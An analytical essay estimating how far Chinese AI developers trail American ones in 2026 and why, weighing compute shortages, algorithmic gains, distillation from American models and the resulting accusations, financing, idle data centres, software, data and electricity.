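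Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag in months, even when both sides share it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, from 1.5-fold a year for small pre-training runs to tenfold a year for the whole training process. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware grows fourfold, the earlier formula converts a tenfold gap in compute into a lag of 11 months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the lag falls to seven and a half months. The American company still has ten times the compute, but the Chinese one reaches any given level of capability sooner than it would with slower algorithmic progress.

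Savings in inference can pass Ho's test even when both sides have them. Suppose a Chinese company has 100,000 chips and uses 80 percent of them to serve customers, while an American company has a million and uses half. The Chinese company has 20,000 chips left for research and the American one has 500,000, 25 times as many. If both then halve the chips they need for serving customers, they have 60,000 and 750,000 left for research, and the ratio falls to 12.5. These shares are invented, but Alibaba's Justin Lin said that serving customers took up most of his company's supply.

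The gain lasts only if customers don't respond to the lower cost by using the model more. They probably did respond that way with V4.1-Flash. Its use grew rapidly in the autumn, and in November DeepSeek had to limit its free service because it lacked computing power.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Finding better algorithms takes chips too. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the $5.6 million figure for training V3 leaves out earlier research and the test runs for its design. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and that the proportions are similar at Chinese companies. Ho takes the large experiment budgets of MiniMax and Zhipu as a sign that copying other companies' methods gives them limited help, since they would need fewer experiments if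 they could simply copy what works.

How well researchers can replace experiments depends on how the two combine to produce research. In the formula from the first section, research output is compute raised to a power a, multiplied by talent raised to the power 1 − a. A company with a tenth of its rival's compute can match the rival's output if it has 10^(a/(1 − a)) times as much talent, through either more researchers or better ones.

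| Exponent on compute (a) | Talent needed to offset a tenfold shortage |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times as much |
| 0.5 | 10 times as much |
| 0.67 | 100 times as much |
| Compute and talent needed in fixed proportions | No amount is enough |

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the exponent using a standard result in economics. If a company spends its money as efficiently as possible, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate from 2024 that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the rest was compute, the exponent on compute is about 0.67. Doubling the number of researchers would then help only as much as having 1.4 times as much compute, and matching OpenAI with a tenth of its compute would take about a hundred times as much talent, which nobody can hire. DeepSeek's lower salaries help, but they come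 nowhere near closing a tenfold gap.

The true exponent could be quite different. Budget shares are a poor guide for a company that can't buy the chips it wants, and both salaries and spending on chips have changed since 2024. Whitfill and Wu, whose work Cunningham and colleagues review, tried in 2025 to measure directly how well researchers can replace experiment compute, but their results were inconclusive. This is one of the most important unknowns in the debate, because if the exponent is 0.3, a moderately better team could beat a company with ten times its chips.

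### Methods that pay more at larger scale

Some algorithms also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues found this when they tried to explain an estimate by Ho and others that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

First they took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its components one at a time for older or alternative versions. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7, but a model with all the changes together was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main design before the Transformer. At this small scale, the known improvements fall far short of a factor of 22,000.

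Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated this trend to a typical training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² operations, the Transformer's advantage grew to 352-fold. They calculated that a better way of dividing compute between larger models and more data contributed another factor of 3.7 at that scale. The remaining improvements added a factor of about 2.6, which brings the total to 3,360. The two improvements that grow with scale account for 88 percent of this total, measured logarithmically. For a run of only 10¹⁶ operations, all the improvements together reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 20.

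A developer with more compute therefore gains more from such a method. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs grew by 63 percent a year while the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. By those figures, a company with ten times its rival's compute gains about 2.2 times as much from switching to Transformers. If both companies switched from LSTMs, the larger one's lead would grow from tenfold to about 22-fold, measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each company's model.

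Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the principle with an extreme formula, in which a model's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Suppose A rises from 1 to 10. A company with T = 1 gains nothing, because it has too little compute to use the better algorithms, while the capability of a model trained with T = 10 rises from 10 to 100.

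The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion on each token, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test anything invented after 2023. They also had little research to draw on about how best to train large LSTMs, so they may have exaggerated the Transformer's advantage. Chinese and American companies all use Transformers now, so the gap between them already reflects this advantage. In the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use, a mixture of experts halves the computing power needed at every scale, so it does not change the gap.

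The finding matters most for the next big invention. A method that works well only at large scale looks unimpressive in a small test, so a company short of chips may discard it. Ho points out that the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. He accepts that they may not have needed all of it to come up with these ideas. But a developer with enough compute to run large tests is more likely to recognise the value of such an idea.

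### When the researchers run on chips

Export controls can't take away a country's human talent, but they can limit its use of AI systems that do research, because those systems run on chips. American developers are using a growing share of their compute to run such systems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't have been more than 1 percent at the start, so the growth is less dramatic than it sounds.

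If AI replaces human researchers, a shortage of chips does more damage. With an exponent of 0.67 and equally good staff, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute produces about 22 percent as much research. If AI systems did all the research, the company could run only a tenth as many of them and would produce 10 percent as much. It would do even worse if its rival's AI researchers were also better. Ho wrote in April that the gains from automated research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The richer companies could then extend their lead even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

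Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research would speed itself up without any additional chips or people if a model one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15 percent more productive. Below that threshold, each improvement helps researchers find the next one, but not enough to keep progress accelerating.

The estimate of the current value comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained roughly 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was small, so each point raised productivity by about 9 percent (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The true value may be lower, because the staff probably overestimated their speed-up, but it also seems to be rising as models improve. If it passes 15 percent at the American companies first, they could speed up while a Chinese developer with too few chips to run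 its own AI researchers falls further behind.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow American companies. AI systems may soon suggest ideas faster than any company can test them, and more AI researchers would then add little. But this would make chips for experiments even more valuable, which would not help a company that has few of them.

Chinese developers may gain more from using AI to make software run faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as this, but note that the gains are limited: a program that already uses half of a chip's potential can at most double in speed. Software for Huawei's chips uses less of their potential to begin with, so AI has more room to improve it. The Shenzhen team that post-trained V4-Pro on Ascends nearly tripled the chips' useful speed, partly with help from an AI agent. That brought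 the chips to about a third of their peak, so even perfect software could not quite triple their speed again.

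## Training on the outputs of American models

Chinese developers can also partly make up for missing chips by training their models on the answers of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. It probably cuts the compute they need for a broad range of skills several-fold. That does not fully offset a tenfold shortage, but it could explain why they trail by about six months rather than eleven. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that they have enough chips, since some of the Chinese models' abilities may depend on compute that American companies used.

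### Borrowing someone else's training

A developer sends many questions to a stronger model (the teacher), keeps the good answers and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents carried by AsiaOne, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of compute because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it many times.

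The teacher needs little compute to write the answers. Suppose it uses 800 billion parameters for each token, the number Liang attributes to the largest American models. Writing 100 billion tokens would then take about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, a sixtieth of the number used in the main training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The student's developer benefits mainly from the training behind those answers, including the failed experiments, and a count of Chinese chips leaves out the compute used for that training.

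### DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models

DeepSeek published the best-known results in January 2025. It trained several smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own R1 model. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares the smaller models' scores with R1's on AIME and MATH, which test competition mathematics, and GPQA, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions.

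| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student is almost as good as R1 on MATH but far behind it on GPQA. The smallest student scores little better on GPQA than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Small models are presumably too small to store the scientific knowledge that GPQA requires.

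This extra training took very little compute. The examples came to about four billion tokens, so one pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. A thousand H100s could do that in about half an hour, at the efficiency assumed earlier. R1 took roughly 5,000 times as much compute. But the comparison greatly exaggerates the saving, because Alibaba had already trained the Qwen models on trillions of tokens, and DeepSeek's examples replaced only the last stage of training.

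Ho's fairer comparison is between distilled models and ordinary ones with the same scores. The distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA scores, and at least a hundred times less than those with the same MATH scores. A reader who saw only the MATH result might conclude that chips hardly matter.

There is little evidence on broader skills. Olmo 3, an open model from the American non-profit Ai2, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Ho treats this as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, since Ai2 also made other improvements. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. Token and parameter counts are only rough measures of compute,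 so Ho concludes only tentatively that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across many skills.

Even a threefold saving would reduce a tenfold gap in compute to an effective gap of 3.3. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, that would cut the lag from 11 months to just under six, about what CAISI measured for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Distillation alone could therefore explain why Zhipu and DeepSeek trail by less than expected from their compute, though there are other possible explanations.

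### What a student still has to do for itself

Ho would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad skills. Developers therefore still need enough chips to pre-train a large model before they can benefit much from distillation. He also warns that distilled models often do well on popular benchmarks but worse in general, particularly at recalling facts. That would fit the finding that Chinese models trail further on private tests than on public ones, although tuning a model to the public tests would also produce this gap.

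Training on another model's outputs is also limited in how well it can teach reasoning. Nathan Lambert points out that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts at problems, to reason well across many kinds of task. Generating those attempts takes a lot of compute. A teacher model can help by writing practice problems or grading the attempts, but the student model has to generate the attempts itself.

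Distillation also works better for catching up than for overtaking, because a developer has to wait until the teacher model is available, then collect its answers and train on them. American companies can keep their best models private or offer them only to selected customers.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a figure for each company. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. The last column of the table uses Lambert's rough guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange.

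| Accused company | Accusation | Exchanges alleged | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Moonshot | September | 23 million | 230 billion |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and details attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to the new model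 within 24 hours.

The companies wanted other kinds of training data besides answers to copy. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade responses for reinforcement learning, write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and suggest how to answer politically sensitive questions without breaching Chinese censorship rules.

OpenAI has made similar accusations against the same three companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Constantin reports that in September OpenAI also accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

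The American government made the strongest accusations. In September three of its security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They also accused Alibaba, Zhipu and StepFun, and called distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy. They said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data.

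Some of the agencies' details are hard to accept. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 also came out after the period they give for the distillation.

### How much did it contribute?

China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, *Global Times*). Chinese officials had told the US Commerce Department at a July meeting in Chengdu that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they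 made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

Distillation is common, as the ministry says, and is not in itself illegal. But neither fact addresses the accusation that the companies used false accounts and broke the terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models.

Anthropic is in a good position to know how many requests it received, though outsiders can't check its logs. It cannot see how much the answers improved anyone's model. It also has an interest, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls. It argues that fast Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that people are wrong to treat this progress as proof that the controls don't work.

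The volumes Anthropic alleges support that argument much better for MiniMax and Moonshot than for DeepSeek. Lambert thinks roughly 100 billion tokens could noticeably improve a model's post-training. The 1.5 billion tokens attributed to DeepSeek are less than half of what the company used to distil R1 into the Qwen models, so Claude's answers probably explain little of its success. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other American companies, which have not published comparable figures.

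Researchers can find some evidence in the models' outputs by comparing the words and phrases each model uses unusually often and guessing which models learned from which. Ho writes that such comparisons could suggest DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but he doesn't know how much weight to give them. Models also pick up these patterns from AI-written text on the internet, without anyone intending it.

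People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reports. The second view is more convincing. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, yet K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose. A model that only imitated Fable 5 would seldom beat it, so Moonshot must have made improvements of its own or trained K3 on other models' outputs too. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distilled models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting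 industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This is only partly true. A thousand H100s could train a model as large as V4-Pro on 130 billion tokens in about a day. The chips matter much more for pre-training the model before distillation and for reinforcement learning afterwards.

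### The restrictions of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened access in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that from 12 November, Anthropic's policy explicitly bars companies that are based in unsupported regions such as China, or that are controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. Anthropic called this a clarification of its existing policy. Since 20 November OpenAI has reviewed outside services that connect users directly to its models, and these services must investigate suspected violations.

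OpenAI's change may matter more, because resellers were the main way around the old restrictions. A formal ban had not prevented 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Both companies have also made their models' outputs harder to learn from. The security agencies recommend doing this by subtly altering the answers to requests that look like distillation.

These safeguards have already slowed Moonshot's work, a person familiar with the company told Reuters. But Moonshot responded by turning to Google's and Meta's latest models, so it has lost only some of the models whose outputs it trains on. Chinese developers can also keep using the answers they have already collected and the American open-weight models they have downloaded.

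If Chinese models fall further behind after losing access to these outputs, distillation was probably hiding some of the chip shortage's effect. By the formula used earlier, a developer that had used distillation to cut its computing needs threefold would fall about five months further behind if it lost that entire saving. If the lag stays the same, distillation may have mattered little, or developers may have switched to distilling other models.

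Washington restricted overseas rental of compute in the same weeks, which complicates this test. Losing all rented compute would set an average developer back by an estimated four months, and that delay would be hard to distinguish in the overall lag from the effect being tested. Ahmed's forecast of a lag of up to nine months includes both effects.

Comparing developers could help separate the effects of the two changes. Moonshot trains its models on rented chips abroad and is heavily exposed to both changes. Zhipu is probably less exposed to the rental rule, because it has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips, but the security agencies say it distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. If Zhipu slows down about as much as Moonshot, the loss of American outputs is the more likely cause.

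Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. Constantin reports that one of Reuters' sources partly blamed the tougher safeguards against distillation. The rental rule can explain little of the delay so far, because it doesn't apply to existing rentals until February, but it could push the release into 2027. However, GLM-5.5 is almost twice as large as V4-Pro, and models of that size are often late for purely technical reasons.

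Which abilities suffer would be another clue. Anthropic says the campaigns mostly targeted coding, the use of software tools and reasoning over long tasks, so losing access to Claude should slow progress in those areas first. A shortage of chips for pre-training should also reduce how much a model knows about the world, which is where DeepSeek thought a lack of compute had hurt V3.2.

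## Other limits: money, idle data centres and software

Money is the only other limit supported by evidence about as good as that for chips. It probably held back Chinese start-ups more than the chip shortage did in 2025, and could become the industry's main limit if chips become easier to get. Software comes second. Engineers have measured its effects, but most of them would disappear if developers could buy Nvidia's chips. Many Chinese chips stand idle, though the counts are poor and few of those chips would suit the best developers. There is less evidence that Chinese companies trail by choice, and less still that they lack data. Electricity comes last, since China seems to have plenty.

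### The gap in spending

Chinese companies will spend about 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, according to *Examining China's AI Financing*, a survey of 13 companies by the American research firm Rhodium Group. American companies will spend about $800 billion on data centres, almost six times as much. The credit rating agency Moody's forecasts a similar gap, with $140 billion to $165 billion a year for China's leading technology companies and over $785 billion for the six largest American ones (Caixin Global, 2026).

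This spending gap would matter even without export controls. If Chinese companies could buy the same chips as American ones at the same prices, their budgets would get them a little over a sixth as much compute. By the lag formula used earlier, with effective compute growing 12-fold a year, they would trail by about eight months. A tenfold compute gap gives a lag of 11 months. At present budgets, unrestricted access to chips would therefore shorten an average developer's lag by only about three months. The gain would be larger if companies responded by spending more, so it matters whether the chip shortage is keeping their spending low.

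### Which way the cause runs

McGuire said in December 2025 that American cloud companies were outspending Chinese ones seven to one, mainly because Chinese companies could not get enough chips to fill large data centres.

The best evidence for this comes from comparing Tencent with Alibaba. Rhodium Group found that Tencent's capital spending drifted down in 2025 because the company had trouble getting AI chips. Alibaba could make its own chips and had better access to data centres abroad. Alibaba's investment rose from 86 billion yuan to 126 billion in the year to March 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Both companies are large and profitable, so a lack of money does not explain the difference well.

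Spending also jumped when the supply of chips improved. SMIC made more chips in 2026, and Tencent nearly tripled its investment in the second quarter compared with a year earlier. McGuire had cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the big Chinese internet companies' spending would stay roughly flat until 2027. The projection was wrong, but the reason it failed supports his explanation. (Demand for AI also grew quickly in 2026, so better supply was probably not the only cause.)

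A rough calculation suggests that the large companies now have more money than chips to spend it on. If half of the $139 billion goes on chips, it would buy 3.7 million H100e at the price in Megaspeed's records, about $19,000 each. That is twice the stock inside China, and Chinese chipmakers will produce only about 1.1 million in 2026. Their chips also cost more for the same computing power. At Epoch AI's assumed price for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, an H100e costs about $40,000. The controls therefore reduce the computing power a Chinese budget can buy, so part of the apparent shortage of money is due to a shortage of good chips.

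In their plans for 2027, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of the money they had set aside for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). They had the money for Nvidia's products but no longer expect to be able to spend all of it on them.

### Start-ups ran short of money first

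The start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised only about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) from private investors in 2025, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of Rhodium Group's study. At $25,000 each, that would have bought about 50,000 H100s if the companies had spent nothing on staff, electricity or buildings. That year, Zhipu and MiniMax's combined compute budget was less than a tenth of Anthropic's. A lack of money probably explains more of that gap than export controls do, since both companies could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad.

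In the first eight months of 2026 the same four companies raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion), twenty times as much. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares to the public in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. The chip shortage was getting worse during these months, so it was probably not the main reason investors had put in so little before.

For the start-ups, the main limit seems to have shifted from money to chips during 2026. Liang doubted that DeepSeek could find enough chips to spend its new money on, and Moonshot went looking for Nvidia chips in Europe.

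Chinese AI start-ups still have far less money than their American rivals. Together they raised about $16 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The two figures come from different datasets, but that alone can't explain a tenfold gap.

### Low revenue

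Chinese developers also earn much less from AI. The table gives annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. The figures come from 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, an account of Epoch AI's October study.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
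| Zhipu | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The six Chinese companies earn about $11 billion, a tenth of the American total. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models, so they leave out what AI adds to advertising and other businesses.

A lack of chips costs Chinese developers some revenue, as when Zhipu limited new subscriptions, but low prices probably cost them more. A task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on Anthropic's best models. Chinese developers also give away their models' weights, which lets other companies sell the same models. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash the same day it began offering the model on OpenRouter in August 2026. Within 20 days, 26 competitors were offering it too, and Zhipu's share of the model's tokens had fallen from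 88 percent to 22 percent. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8 percent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. With more chips, these developers could serve more customers themselves, but competitors could still undercut them.

Low revenue has not stopped the industry from investing so far. Chinese companies are investing about $13 for each dollar that their AI models earn in a year, compared with less than $8 in the United States, counting only OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The rest of the money has to come from other sources, and it could become harder to raise.

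*China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium Group study, expects financing to be "probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over after investment in 2025, but spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in during the first half of 2026. The American giants' surplus also shrank, from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, but they borrowed $163 billion to keep building. Chinese companies depend more on bank loans and on selling shares, and the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, fell 43 percent between late July and November.

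Investors have not stopped investing, however. DeepSeek had reportedly raised another 105.5 billion yuan by mid-November, well into that fall. Cytera (2026), in *The AI Financial Fault Line*, argues that China's way of financing AI may survive a downturn better than America's. State funds and similar bodies supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, and they can continue when private investors pull back. But Rhodium Group expects the state to keep favouring chipmakers over the leading AI developers, so public money may do more to relieve the shortage of chips than the developers' shortage of cash.

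### The cost of leaving Nvidia's software

In the Shenzhen test, poor software held the Ascends to about a third of the speed they later reached, which is the clearest measurement of its effect. By the lag formula, losing two thirds of its compute would delay a developer by about five months. A developer would face the full delay only if it did all its work on Chinese chips with untuned software, and no leading developer does. Poor software can also waste a project, as in the failed attempt to train R2 on Ascends.

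The software limit is shrinking. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April that Huawei had made the Ascend 950PR more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA, so developers can switch from Nvidia more easily. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang considered the small output of Chinese chips a bigger problem than their software.

The software problem is also largely a result of the chip shortage rather than a separate limit. Chinese developers were using CUDA successfully before the controls, and they would mostly go back to it if they could buy enough Nvidia chips. The work of switching to other software is part of the harm the controls do.

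### Idle chips

Press reports claimed that up to 80 percent of the capacity in some new Chinese data centres was unused in 2025. Corvino guesses that the share is the same for the whole country. If so many chips really are idle, it seems odd that anyone would pay smugglers for more.

This is because a developer can't simply add up spare chips. A hundred sites with 200 H100s each have 20,000 chips in total, about as much compute as DeepSeek had in May 2026. Linked together, they could complete V4-Pro's main training run in two weeks, but any one site would need almost four years. Mixing different chips also wastes capacity, because the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. If half the chips in a cluster run at half speed and all get the same amount of work, the cluster delivers only two thirds of what its chips could do separately. Even a large, uniform cluster may do little useful work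 if its owner lacks skilled engineers.

Some owners probably bought chips without having customers for them. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes money, much of it from the state, arriving faster than the industry can absorb it. In November 2026 an official Communist Party publication warned against investing in data centres without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion*.

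DeepSeek's position suggests that the idle chips were of little use to the best developers. If 80 percent of the 1.8 million H100e inside China were idle, 2 percent of them would have more than doubled DeepSeek's compute. Liang was willing to pay a premium for Nvidia chips, so he would presumably have bought idle ones if they had been suitable and for sale. Either the idle chips were unsuitable or not for sale, or far fewer than 80 percent were idle.

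The idle share has probably fallen since 2025. ByteDance's Doubao models were handling over 120 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). If they used 40 billion parameters for each token, as in the earlier worked example, that would keep about 280,000 H100s busy around the clock, more than Corvino estimated for all Chinese AI services. ByteDance surely needs fewer, because it can use smaller models and reuse earlier calculations, but demand on this scale still leaves less capacity idle. The tripling of server prices by late 2026 also suggests that few good chips were still unused.

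Idle chips weaken the claim that American policy alone causes the shortage. If Chinese companies and officials had put the same chips into fewer, larger and better-run clusters, the leading developers would have had more compute under the same export rules.

### Cheap models and other goals

Some of the lag could reflect Chinese companies' goals. Kyle Chan argues that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and government offices, rather than pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. He thinks the industry as a whole also concentrates on efficient models, wide adoption and robots. A company with those goals could reasonably accept being six months behind in return for a model that costs a tenth as much.

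However, Chan attributes this focus partly to limited compute and capital. Liang gave a similar explanation for DeepSeek's low costs. In remarks collected by the Chinese outlet elsewhere别处发生, he said that a developer with limited compute can train a larger model if it computes more efficiently, while big companies can solve the problem by adding resources. He said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI and described products as by-products.

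The way Chinese companies use their chips also suggests that they are not content to trail. DeepSeek uses more than 70 percent of its compute for training instead of serving customers, according to 张. Zhipu is working on a model almost twice as large as V4-Pro. Different goals may explain why Chinese companies charge so little and publish so much, but they explain the lag at the frontier less well. Even a company that wants only cheap, popular models needs a lot of compute to run them.

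### Data and electricity

McGuire considers China equal to or ahead of the United States in data and electricity. DeepSeek does not seem to be running out of text, since it trained V3 on about 15 trillion tokens and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion.

Chinese developers may be weak in data prepared by experts, and Liang thought more chips could not quickly fix this. The alleged campaigns to collect Claude's answers also suggest that these developers have too few good examples of their own. But models can generate some of this data, so more chips would probably ease the shortage somewhat.

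*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) puts China ahead of the rich democracies in energy but behind in chips and cloud infrastructure. China's AI chips need fairly little electricity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, all 1.8 million H100e inside China would need less than 4 gigawatts, and Chinese data centres have at least 24 gigawatts of capacity. Chan notes that Huawei's large systems use more power than comparable American ones for the same work, but a country with power to spare can supply the extra.
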